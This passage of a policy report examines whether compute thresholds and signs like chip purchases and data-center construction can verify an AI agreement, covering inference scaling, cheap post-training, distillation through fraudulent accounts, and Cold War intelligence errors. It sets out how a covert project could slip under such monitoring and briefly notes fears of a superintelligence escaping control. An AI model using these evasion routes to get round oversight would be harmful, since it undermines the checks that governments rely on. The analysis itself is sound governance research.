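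European regulators, by contrast, face pressure to raise their compute threshold. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has no automatic formula for updates, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10²⁶. That makes sense for a rule meant to single out the leading models, whose training compute has grown about 5x a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But a rule meant to keep every model below a fixed level of danger has to become stricter, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

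Another reply to Hooker, made in the 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*, is to use compute only as a first filter. Models trained with compute above a threshold would be examined more closely, and the findings would determine the restrictions. Large but harmless models would pass the tests, but dangerous models below the threshold would go untested. The threshold would therefore have to be lowered as well, and each reduction would give testers more harmless models to examine.

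### Who leads, and when a danger level arrives

Compute predicts which developer is ahead better than it predicts when someone will reach a particular level of danger. Developers working at the same time can use many of the same published methods, so the one with more compute tends to have the better model. On Ho and colleagues' common scale, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 points at their average value of *k*. The best models were improving by 0.55 points a year, so a tenfold advantage in compute was equivalent to about eight months of progress.

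That helps a government compare a rival's data centers with its own, but it doesn't show which of two closely matched developers is ahead. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 points of one another, a gap that roughly three times as much compute would close, so better methods could easily reverse their order.

Predicting when someone will reach a fixed level of danger requires both *C* and *g*. Even if *C* were known to be 10²⁶ FLOP, Ho's interval of 2x to 50x a year would mean that the required compute falls to the 10²⁴ line in 1.2 to 6.6 years. Counting from December 2026, that is between early 2028 and the middle of 2033.

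Whether a project's relative or absolute capability matters more depends on the harm. If the fear is that a rival will gain a military advantage, its relative capability matters more, and a covert project that falls steadily behind becomes less worrying. But a model that can help someone design a pathogen doesn't become safe when better models appear. A project well behind the leaders could still reach that level, and the compute it needs would fall every year.

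### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

The yearly gain may be rising. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Someone who followed only Anthropic's training compute would therefore have missed it. The researchers tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. They also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

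The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports 1.1x to 2.9x, depending on how the researchers analyzed the benchmarks, and 1.4x when they included models from other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3x to 3x. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

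METR measured how fast capabilities were improving, not how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability was falling, but the two are related. If better methods arrive twice as fast, each year brings what used to be two years of gains, so *g* becomes *g*². A gain of 3x a year becomes 9x, and the compute needed for the capability in the example falls below the line in 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

The effect could be larger still, because growth in compute accounted for about half of the earlier progress on Ho and colleagues' central estimates. If compute growth has not sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. A gain of 3x would then become 27x, and the crossing would take 1.4 years. These calculations describe what Anthropic could do with its own methods. A covert project elsewhere would benefit only as those methods leaked or other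 researchers rediscovered them.

Verifiers would therefore need some way to notice that progress had sped up. Ho and colleagues tested a detection method on simulated benchmark scores. It usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but on average it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none. When they applied it to real scores, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast from April 2024. Governments could use a method like this to decide when to review a threshold, but it produces too many false alarms to be a good basis for lowering one automatically. It would also miss any acceleration in models that developers kept to themselves.

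## Whether capability gains after training escape the early indicators

A model can become much more capable after its main training run. Its developer can let it compute for longer on each task, train it further, give it better tools, or teach it with answers from a stronger model. Much of this can happen on chips the developer already has. A government that relies on construction sites and declared training runs may therefore underestimate a rival, although running a model at scale still takes a lot of hardware.

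### Letting a model work for longer

Inference-time compute is the computation used to run a model. It grows with the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes. Someone who wants better results can let the model reason at length before answering, let it test and correct its own work, or run it many times and keep the best attempt.

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson studied the tradeoff between training and inference compute in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* recounts that they expected each technique to cut one kind of compute about tenfold while raising the other somewhat more than tenfold. For example, the programming system AlphaCode could match a version trained with ten times as much compute by using about 30 times as much inference compute. Combining techniques might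 save a factor of 100 or even 1,000. They thought a million times more inference could replace a thousand times more training on tasks where a computer could check answers with little compute. They expected few useful tasks to meet that condition, but named hacking as a possible exception.

A compute threshold and a system for declaring training runs would both miss gains of this kind, because they involve no training. Compute accounting would record the chip time as ordinary use. Chip orders and building sites would reveal the gain only if the user needed more chips than they already had.

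### Ord's argument about training thresholds

The philosopher Toby Ord turned this trade into a challenge to AI regulation. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggested a rule of thumb:

*effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference*

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP gets 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) the usual inference, the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform almost like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Ord wrote that this threatened to break the whole approach of regulating models by training compute.

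Ord also explained why the threat might be smaller than the formula suggests. Many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more inference doesn't help, and a model at the level of GPT-4 might not benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase. But developers were raising the plateaus quickly. OpenAI's o3 had already made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. In October 2025 Ord published a more cautious version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, which says only that inference "complicates" thresholds. Models trained with more compute also benefit from extra inference, so he expected that the most capable models would probably still be ones trained with a lot of compute.

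Data from 2026 partly support the cautious version. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared public test results of models with different amounts of training. Scores leveled off in every period examined, and models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. To reach 70% on a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The paper says that ten times less training requires about 25 times more inference, though the ratio between those two token counts is only about 14. It also had few data points, relied on estimates of training compute, and did not study repeated attempts at the same task.

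The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did allow repeated attempts, and found that performance often levels off only at large token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with much larger token budgets than usual. On the FrontierMath benchmark, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On a medical benchmark, a far larger budget increase added almost nothing. On a set of hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

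The institute thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. That fits the 2023 expectation about hacking, and it is a problem for an agreement because hacking is one of the capabilities governments worry about. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of hacking tasks the best models complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to finish a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. But the models in these tests learned whether they had succeeded, and a real attacker may not get such clear feedback. Further gains also take increasing amounts of compute, since AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points.

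### What it costs to match a larger model

Suppose that ten times more inference gives the same gain as three times more training, the bottom of Ord's range. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in the 2025 draft treaty, would then need 100 times the usual inference to match one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

To compare the compute required, assume that the smaller model has 100 billion parameters, that each token takes two operations per parameter, and that a hard task normally takes a million tokens. The larger model would have about three times as many parameters, since developers who want the most from their training compute usually increase parameters and data by the same factor. An H100-day is one H100 running for a day at the 40% utilization assumed earlier.

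| | Training | One task | A million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, usual inference | 29,000 H100-days | 8 H100-minutes | 5,800 H100s |
| Smaller model, 100 times the inference | 29,000 H100-days | 14 H100-hours | 580,000 H100s |
| Larger model, usual inference | 260,000 H100-days | 25 H100-minutes | 17,000 H100s |

For a single task, using the smaller model takes far less compute than training the larger one. A server with eight H100s could finish the task in under two hours, provided the work splits into attempts that run in parallel. At a million tasks a day, the smaller model's extra inference would within half a day use more compute than training the larger model. The two options use equal compute at around 410,000 tasks, so anyone who expected to run more than that would save compute by training the larger model and breaking the limit.

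Real costs would be somewhat higher, because chips are often less efficient at generating text than at training. The exchange rate between training and inference compute matters more. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, the smaller model would need about 22 times the usual inference instead of 100. If its performance plateaued first, no amount of inference would be enough.

### One dangerous use and mass use

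Defenders of early indicators can reply that inference runs on the same chips as training. In the example, a million tasks a day would need more than 600 megawatts, which is hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used about half of its compute that year for inference. Barnett adds that if dangerous capabilities need a lot of inference, they may be feasible only on large clusters that an agreement would already be monitoring.

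This is a good reply for harms that depend on scale. A state that wanted to run hundreds of thousands of copies of a model at once as researchers or hackers would need a huge number of chips, whatever threshold the model had passed. Heavy inference would even limit the danger at first because, as Ord points out, if each copy needs 100 times the compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies.

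The reply fails if the harm needs only one success. Someone who wants a single pathogen design or a way into one power grid could run an afternoon's job on chips that are already installed, perhaps rented by the hour. Chip orders and data center construction would give no warning of this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories, so there would be many chips to choose from.

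Even the signs of mass use may become harder to read. Inference doesn't need one large data center, because separate sites can answer separate requests. This makes satellite images less useful and chip records more important. Each chip also does more than it used to. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. An analyst who tracked only computing capacity would have missed more than half of the growth in capacity to run agents.

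Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the price of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks also fell, by a median factor of 73 a year, or 27 in a calculation that leaves out an outlier. Part of this comes from cheaper chips and better-trained models, so the number of chips needed probably falls more slowly. But if that number fell even tenfold in a year, the service that needed 580,000 H100s would need 58,000 and about 10% of the original power.

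### More training and better tools

Post-training can improve a model for much less than the cost of the original training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviewed methods such as teaching a model to use a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, and organizing copies of it into an agent. For each method, it estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark. Most methods were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Any extra training they required typically cost less than 1% of the original run.

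Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat a model trained with 20 times as much compute on some tests of facts and arithmetic. Its extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as the main run. Step-by-step reasoning needed no extra training and improved results on many benchmarks by as much as increasing training compute at least ninefold would, though each answer took about ten times as much compute to produce.

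Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments and were not very confident in any single one. The gains were often limited to certain tasks. A calculator, for example, doesn't help a model answer history questions. Many of the methods are now standard, so someone improving a 2026 model could not expect all the same gains.

Early indicators would miss most of the work that improves a model after training. Writing better software around a model takes programmers but hardly any chips. Post-training that used one percent of the compute of a 10²⁴ FLOP run would take 10²² FLOP, which ten H100s can perform in a month. The 2025 draft treaty includes a separate ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP to limit the problem, but about 100 H100s could reach that threshold in a month, and an inspector would have to know where the chips were to enforce the ban.

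Large-scale reinforcement learning is easier to notice. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the main training run, and Ord puts the post-training at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. That would occupy 100,000 H100s for about a month, so it would show up in the same places as any other large run if the rules counted post-training compute. Ord saw little improvement from this compute and suspected that reinforcement learning was extremely inefficient. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data are thin and that efficiency has probably improved a lot since OpenAI's early reasoning models. If it has, developers will be able to get the same gains from smaller runs, which are harder to see.

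### Learning from a stronger model

A developer with few chips can also train a model on the answers of a better one. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that training on the better model's detailed explanations improved the weaker model as much as about ten times more training compute would, for about 2.5% of the cost of the weaker model's main training run.

By 2026 developers were doing this on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents in November and found that developers were using American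 models' answers in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to offset limits on chips.

Monitoring the student's chips would reveal very little. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, a 100-billion-parameter model could train on all of them with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 20 H100s running for a month. The best evidence would be in the teacher's records, where thousands of new accounts sending systematic questions might stand out. Those records could give an early warning, since the questions come before the student has learned from the answers. But the company that runs the teacher owns those records, and none exist if the student's developer downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately.

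A student model usually remains less capable than its teacher, so distillation spreads capabilities more than it creates them. A cap on new training would not stop this spread, because the larger existing models would stay in use. A new model trained just under the draft treaty's limit could learn from them and become much more capable than expected from its own training compute.

Ord's second argument is that a model might learn from itself. A developer would give it extra inference so that it produced better answers, train it to give those answers directly, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way in 2017. Within 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and the final model played at a professional level even without searching ahead. But many real tasks lack the clear win or loss that Go provides, and as of October 2025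 Ord had seen no laboratory succeed with language models. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe whether any had done so since, but thinks falling costs have made it more feasible. He considers this a more serious challenge to thresholds than extra inference alone.

Careless compute accounting could also miss this loop. In the earlier example, a laboratory explained 5.5 million of its 9 million chip-days by showing that the chips had been answering users' questions. Chips that generate training data do almost the same computation, so inspectors would need to know who received the answers to tell the difference.

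### Proposals to monitor inference

Existing compute thresholds do not cover inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people use models. These include checks on customers' identities, technical proof of which model a provider is running, and inspection of a model's written reasoning. Some commercial technology already exists for 15 of the 20.

That sounds more advanced than it is, because the rating means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology for something. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. His ratings are also based on what large commercial providers do, so they reveal little about models that people run on their own machines. Checking customers is also harder for inference than for training. A large training job has one identifiable customer, but an inference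 provider handles enormous numbers of small requests, many sent by software, and reading them would intrude on users' privacy.

Under an agreement, these measures would work best against private users and foreign customers of cooperative companies. A provider could report a little-known customer who suddenly bought 10,000 times the usual inference for one task. The warning would come very late, because the whole job in the worked example took less than two hours on one server. The provider would have to stop the job automatically and investigate afterward.

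Barnett describes two stricter options if a catastrophically dangerous model already exists. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as weapons research, or verify that chips run only approved models. He would rather prevent such a model from being trained, which is also the approach preferred in the 2025 treaty, because a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

Regulators could instead adjust the threshold. Ord considers a rule covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and those above 10²⁴ FLOP whose developers have prepared them for heavy inference. He admits this would blur a clear line. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, so that protections apply before a model reaches a level known to be dangerous. The buffer might have to be large. If extra inference were equivalent to nine times more training compute and post-training to five times more,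 and the two multiplied, a rule meant to exclude anything as capable as a 10²⁴ FLOP model would need a limit of about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The gains probably overlap, so this limit is probably lower than necessary, but about 20 H100s could reach it in a month.

Tests with large token budgets are expensive, but they could give a more useful warning because they show what a model will be able to do for ordinary users once inference becomes cheaper. AISI's 14-hour result used 50 million tokens, so anyone limited to 2.5 million could not have obtained it. If the price per token falls twentyfold, 50 million tokens will cost what 2.5 million did, and those users could get the same result from the same model. A government that had seen AISI's result would have had until then to prepare, at least for models it was allowed to test.

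## What past false alarms and missed warnings show

Intelligence services have long used rivals' factories and purchases to judge their weapons, and some of those judgments were badly wrong. In three well-known cases, American analysts saw real signs of production or procurement but greatly overestimated the threat or inferred one that did not exist. In other cases, weapons arrived years earlier or in greater numbers than they expected. Several causes of these errors would also affect anyone who counts AI chips.

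### Bombers that flew past twice

In July 1955 the Soviet Union flew its new long-range jet bomber, the Bison, at a Moscow air show. Western guests saw about thirty, but Weapons and Warfare explains that a smaller group flew past, turned around out of sight and flew past again. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) calls this kind of display "deterrence on the cheap".

The trick worked partly because the number looked plausible. American analysts estimated Soviet bomber production from the size of the factories and assumed that output would rise as workers gained practice. They expected several hundred heavy bombers by about 1960, and the Air Force projected a strike force of more than a thousand. CIA analysts objected that Soviet industry didn't have enough production lines or aluminum forges to build a thousand Bisons, but nobody could check the airfields.

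In July 1956 the CIA began to check them with the U-2, a spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters. According to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*, the first flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons. The Bisons might have been elsewhere, so this did not prove that the Soviets weren't building them, but it made a fleet of hundreds hard to believe. The White House used the evidence to turn down Air Force requests for more B-52s. Because the flights were secret, the CIA could not tell Congress where its new figures came from, and the argument continued. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959), a declassified estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, put the Soviet heavy bomber force at only 135 in mid-1960.

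### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Early in 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. The CIA accepted the boast as fact in a paper that June, according to an internal history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

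Some evidence already pointed against a rapid Soviet missile buildup. In November 1958, a panel of missile experts advising the CIA expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by the following July. By August 1959 the Soviets had carried out only 15, and the panel concluded that they were working at a deliberate pace. It still thought they might have 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962.

Analysts based the official estimate for 1959 on how many missiles Soviet planners would need for purposes such as destroying American bomber bases, and how many the factories could supply. The forecast ranged from the output of one plant to the output of two. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented, believing that the Soviets wanted decisive superiority and would build more after 1961. The table compares both forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts later established.

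| | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The main forecast of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Soviet factories may well have been able to produce that many, but Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the first model, the SS-6. Its supercooled fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, and its launch sites needed a huge amount of equipment. The Soviets preferred to wait for a smaller successor. American analysts saw continuing SS-6 tests and assumed that wide deployment would follow.

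In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that new estimates showed no missile gap. Analysts were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Senators attacked the change at a hearing a week later. Their suspicion was understandable, since a legislator has no way to check a claim about a rival's intentions. But the new method was an improvement, even though its forecasts were still far too high.

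Institutional interests made the forecasts worse. The *National Intelligence Estimate* of August 1960 contained three competing forecasts and 36 dissenting footnotes. For mid-1963, the Army and Navy expected 200 missiles, the CIA's director 400 and the Air Force 700. Bird and Bird observe that the most exaggerated figures came from the service that would gain most from a large threat. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had a reason to prefer low numbers, but even their forecast was more than twice the true figure.

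Analysts looked for signs of a large missile program that would be hard to hide. They calculated from American missile contractors' information that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, but they saw no trace of such an effort. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only the test range. Air Force officers replied that the United States was failing to collect the evidence, and nobody could refute this, because the U-2 had not photographed most of the areas where missiles might be. President Eisenhower had stopped the flights for 16 months, partly because of Soviet protests. On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on a mission that would have photographed two real missile sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

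Satellites provided the missing coverage. The first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. The official estimate that June was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. An early September memo, published by the Office of the Historian, conceded that this was probably too high. On September 21, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force still put the number at about 50.

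The September estimate was still too high, but it also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the true number was 91. Analysts could forecast almost two years ahead quite accurately because they had found a few sites under construction and knew how long such sites took to finish. The missile gap therefore supports watching construction more than its reputation suggests.

### Tubes that could have been for centrifuges

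In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. Authorities in the Middle East seized a shipment. According to the CIA's account, printed by National Review, an Iraqi agent tried to get the tubes back by saying they were for race-car parts. UN sanctions barred Iraq from buying the tubes for any purpose, so its secrecy did not show what they were for.

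The CIA believed the tubes were for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, quoted in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, records the agency's argument that the tubes were better than any known conventional weapon required, including 81-millimeter rockets. The CIA also inferred from the number of tubes that a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges was planned, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003).

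The Energy Department, whose laboratories employed centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes were for rockets and could explain details that the CIA considered suspicious. The CIA thought Iraq had agreed to pay a premium, which suggested that the tubes mattered a great deal, but when the Energy Department asked an American manufacturer for a price, the quote was higher than what Iraq had agreed to pay. Other engineers suggested that a crude rocket might need such good tubes because inexperienced designers copying a foreign rocket would be afraid to depart from its specifications, according to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*. But the CIA brought in a team of people who had built centrifuges, and they judged the tubes better suited to nuclear use.

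Everyone agreed that Iraq could modify the tubes to make centrifuges. The dispute was about whether it intended to, and the tubes were weak evidence of that. In October 2002 most agencies nevertheless concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. Officials later pointed out to The New York Times that the Energy Department had largely agreed about the restart. The department was right about the tubes but wrong about the program, because the other evidence it relied on was also poor.

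Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) returned to Iraq in November 2002. Within about two months, they provisionally found that the tubes matched a copied rocket design and were "not directly suitable" for centrifuges (quoted in Prather, *Smoking Rockets*). The United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003. Investigators then found that Iraq had not revived the program.

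The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons (Arms Control Association). It found that their judgment on nuclear weapons depended chiefly on the aluminum tubes (excerpted in OnTheIssues, 2005), and it criticized analysts for not making clear how much they were assuming (quoted in Drumheller and Monaghan). The commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence. Mistaken assumptions and institutional loyalty can probably produce such an error without dishonesty.

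### Weapons that came sooner than expected

The opposite error was at least as serious. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union might test an atomic bomb as early as mid-1950, but more probably by mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on August 29, 1949. The United States found out a few days later, when an aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust.

Western intelligence had seen procurement signs in this case as well. It knew an East German chemical works was supplying the Soviets with purified calcium, which is used to make uranium metal. The shipments showed that the program was serious but not how close it was to a bomb. Analysts thought a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviets back, and did not know how much time stolen American designs had saved them. A government that counts a rival's chips could similarly underestimate its progress if the rival has stolen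 better training methods.

When the Gulf War began in 1991, the American target list contained two Iraqi nuclear sites, but UN inspectors later uncovered more than twenty. Iraq had been enriching uranium partly with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned as inefficient. Few people outside Iraq were looking for this method, and much of the equipment passed as ordinary industrial goods. Analysts saw nothing alarming in parts for a real bomb program, the opposite of the mistake others made in 2002, when they took rocket parts as evidence of one.

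The IAEA inspected Iraq throughout the 1980s, but mainly to check the nuclear material that Iraq declared. A system designed to confirm that known material stays in known places can work perfectly and still miss a secret program. After 1991, many states gave the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared work. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns AI researchers not to confuse checking that a country's civilian nuclear program remains civilian with checking that rival states are keeping a nuclear weapons agreement.

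The third case concerns forecasts of numbers rather than dates. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that American defense secretaries had published since 1962 with the numbers the Soviets later deployed. He found that the forecasts were usually too low. In his sample of 51, even the high end of the range reached the actual number only nine times. He was arguing against the popular belief that the Pentagon always exaggerated Soviet deployments and so drove the arms race.

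### Why these cases do not give an error rate

An article in The New York Review of Books disputed Wohlstetter's account, arguing that experts had usually overestimated the danger over the previous twenty years. It blamed officials who treated the worst case in a forecast as the likely one. The two sides were partly talking about different periods. The article's period included the bomber and missile gaps, while Wohlstetter's began just after the correction of 1961.

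Later forecasts erred in the other direction again. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, found that the United States seriously overestimated the Soviet ICBM force of the 1970s, which many feared could destroy American missiles in a first strike. Podvig reports that some projections gave the Soviets as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, more than twice as many as they had.

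Analysts were too optimistic about the Soviet bomb in 1949, too pessimistic in the 1950s, too optimistic again in the 1960s and too pessimistic in the 1970s. They missed Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, then concluded in 2002 that it had one when it did not. One plausible explanation is that people who have just made one kind of error lean toward the other. After missing Iraq's first program, agencies had a strong motive not to miss a second. If this explanation is right, a government that misses one covert data center will probably wrongly identify several others afterward. But these few cases were chosen because they are famous, and the pattern could be a coincidence.

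The same selection makes it impossible to say how often such warnings are wrong. Three false alarms would be a much higher error rate if analysts had drawn similar conclusions from factories and purchases five times than if they had done so five hundred times, and nobody has counted. Successes are also easy to forget because they leave nothing to correct. Few people remember that the September 1961 estimate gave the Soviets 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, aimed mostly at Europe. That was essentially the figure from June, and new evidence had confirmed it.

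Of these examples, Wohlstetter's count comes closest to measuring an error rate, but it covers only one country and a few kinds of weapon over about a decade. The 51 forecasts he counted were also not independent. Defense secretaries revised them each year from largely the same evidence, so one mistaken assumption could make many of them wrong. The history is therefore more useful for understanding how errors arise than for estimating how often they occur.

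### Warnings that people had and did not use

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined why the Japanese attack in 1941 surprised the United States. She used "signal" for a sign that points to a particular danger, and "noise" for the mass of irrelevant or contradictory signs around it. American officials had many signals, including decoded Japanese diplomatic messages, but they also had a great deal of evidence pointing to attacks elsewhere or to no attack. The signals became obvious only after the attack.

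Her account suggests that more information does not always help. A photograph of a new data center is a signal if the building will house a forbidden training run, but it looks the same as a photograph of any other new data center. When companies are building hundreds of data centers for ordinary customers, better coverage produces more noise along with any signal. Analysts benefit more from evidence that separates the two, such as a list of declared sites to compare with what they see.

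Even a clear warning can produce the wrong response. Ten days before Pearl Harbor, Washington warned its commanders in Hawaii that Japan might attack. The Army commander was mainly worried about sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so that sentries could guard them more easily. This made them easier to hit from the air.

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the most damaging failures are usually made by the leaders who receive a warning rather than the agencies that collect and analyze the evidence. The evidence is nearly always ambiguous, so leaders can interpret it to fit the policy they already have. Acting on a warning is expensive and may provoke the attack they fear. False alarms make the next warning less credible. In the spring of 1973, Israel took costly precautions against an Egyptian attack that did not come. In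 October, its leaders saw similar signs and delayed full mobilization until the day Egypt and Syria attacked.

Betts was skeptical of the obvious remedy of assuming the worst every time. A government that did so would spend enormous sums, alarm its rivals and eventually stop listening to its own analysts. He thought reforms could reduce such failures somewhat but not eliminate them. This implies that governments in an AI agreement should expect some false alarms and some missed warnings, whatever indicator they choose.

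### How far the comparison with data centers holds

Vagle (2026) applies this history to AI in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*. He disputes the argument that slower American development would let China win the AI race, because he thinks it misreads Chinese capabilities. The estimates for Horinger and Colossus 2 support him. But the analogy assumes that the error will be an overestimate. Someone could use the example of 1949 to argue the opposite, and neither precedent is evidence about China's data centers.

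The comparison is strongest on the difference between capacity and purpose. Analysts who count the fans on a roof to estimate how many chips a building could hold are doing much the same thing as those who measured Soviet factories. Both methods give roughly an upper limit on what the owner can do. The analysts of 1959 treated such a limit as a guide to Soviet plans. A government would make the same mistake if it calculated how soon a rival's data centers could break a compute threshold and reported that as the expected date of a violation.

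Chips are also harder to interpret than the tubes were. Centrifuge specialists could argue about the tubes' wall thickness and metal quality, but technical expertise can't show what a buyer wants chips for when they serve both purposes equally well.

Worst-case thinking would be at least as tempting with AI. Panda and McKeon point out that the more serious a technology's possible consequences, the harder it is for governments to dismiss the worst scenarios. For AI, they mention the fears that a superintelligence will escape control and that a rival will cross an important threshold first. They argue that good verification should help governments avoid planning for the worst. Early indicators alone may not do this. Air Force officers explained the absence of missile sites in 1960 by saying that nobody had looked in the right places, and a government afraid of hidden chips could say the same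 about every new satellite survey that found none.

Today's institutions also have interests. An AI company that wants subsidies or lighter rules benefits if its government fears a foreign rival, and a chip maker benefits if officials believe that few of its products reach banned buyers. Analysts with no stake in the count would help, but they would still make errors. The CIA did not build bombers or missiles, yet its figures for 1961 were far too high, and it was the main supporter of the centrifuge theory.

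The comparison is weaker in one respect, because checking is easier now. The CIA flew only 24 U-2 missions over the Soviet Union, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*, and each one risked a diplomatic crisis. Today anyone can legally get low-resolution satellite images of a building site every few days. Belief in the missile gap lasted about four years, from 1957 to 1961. A similar mistake about the number of large data centers in a country would probably last no more than a few months.

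Another difference is that the Soviet Union hid its missile factories, while AI companies file for permits, talk to investors and sometimes name their chip suppliers. This publicity can also mislead, because companies announce more than they build. Khrushchev likewise claimed more missiles than the Soviet Union had built, and the CIA believed him when it had no pictures.

Frequent images would help less with the other errors. Photographs from above corrected the bomber and missile gap estimates because analysts only had to count large objects in the open. Finding out what Iraq wanted the tubes for took inspectors who could visit factories and compare parts. Settling a dispute about the purpose of a data center would also take inspectors.

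Imagery might not prevent underestimates either. In September 1961 American intelligence had good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where ICBM sites were most likely. It could still sharply correct its estimate because many suspected sites were empty, and because ICBM sites were large and looked much like those at the test range. A small cluster of chips has no such recognizable layout. And analysts could count every chip correctly and still be wrong about the date, as they were in 1949, if a rival needed far less compute than they believed.

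## How much time an agreement has to respond

In October 1973, Israel's leaders saw signs of an attack but mobilized too late. An AI agreement could fail the same way if governments noticed a violation but needed longer to stop it than the violator needed to finish.

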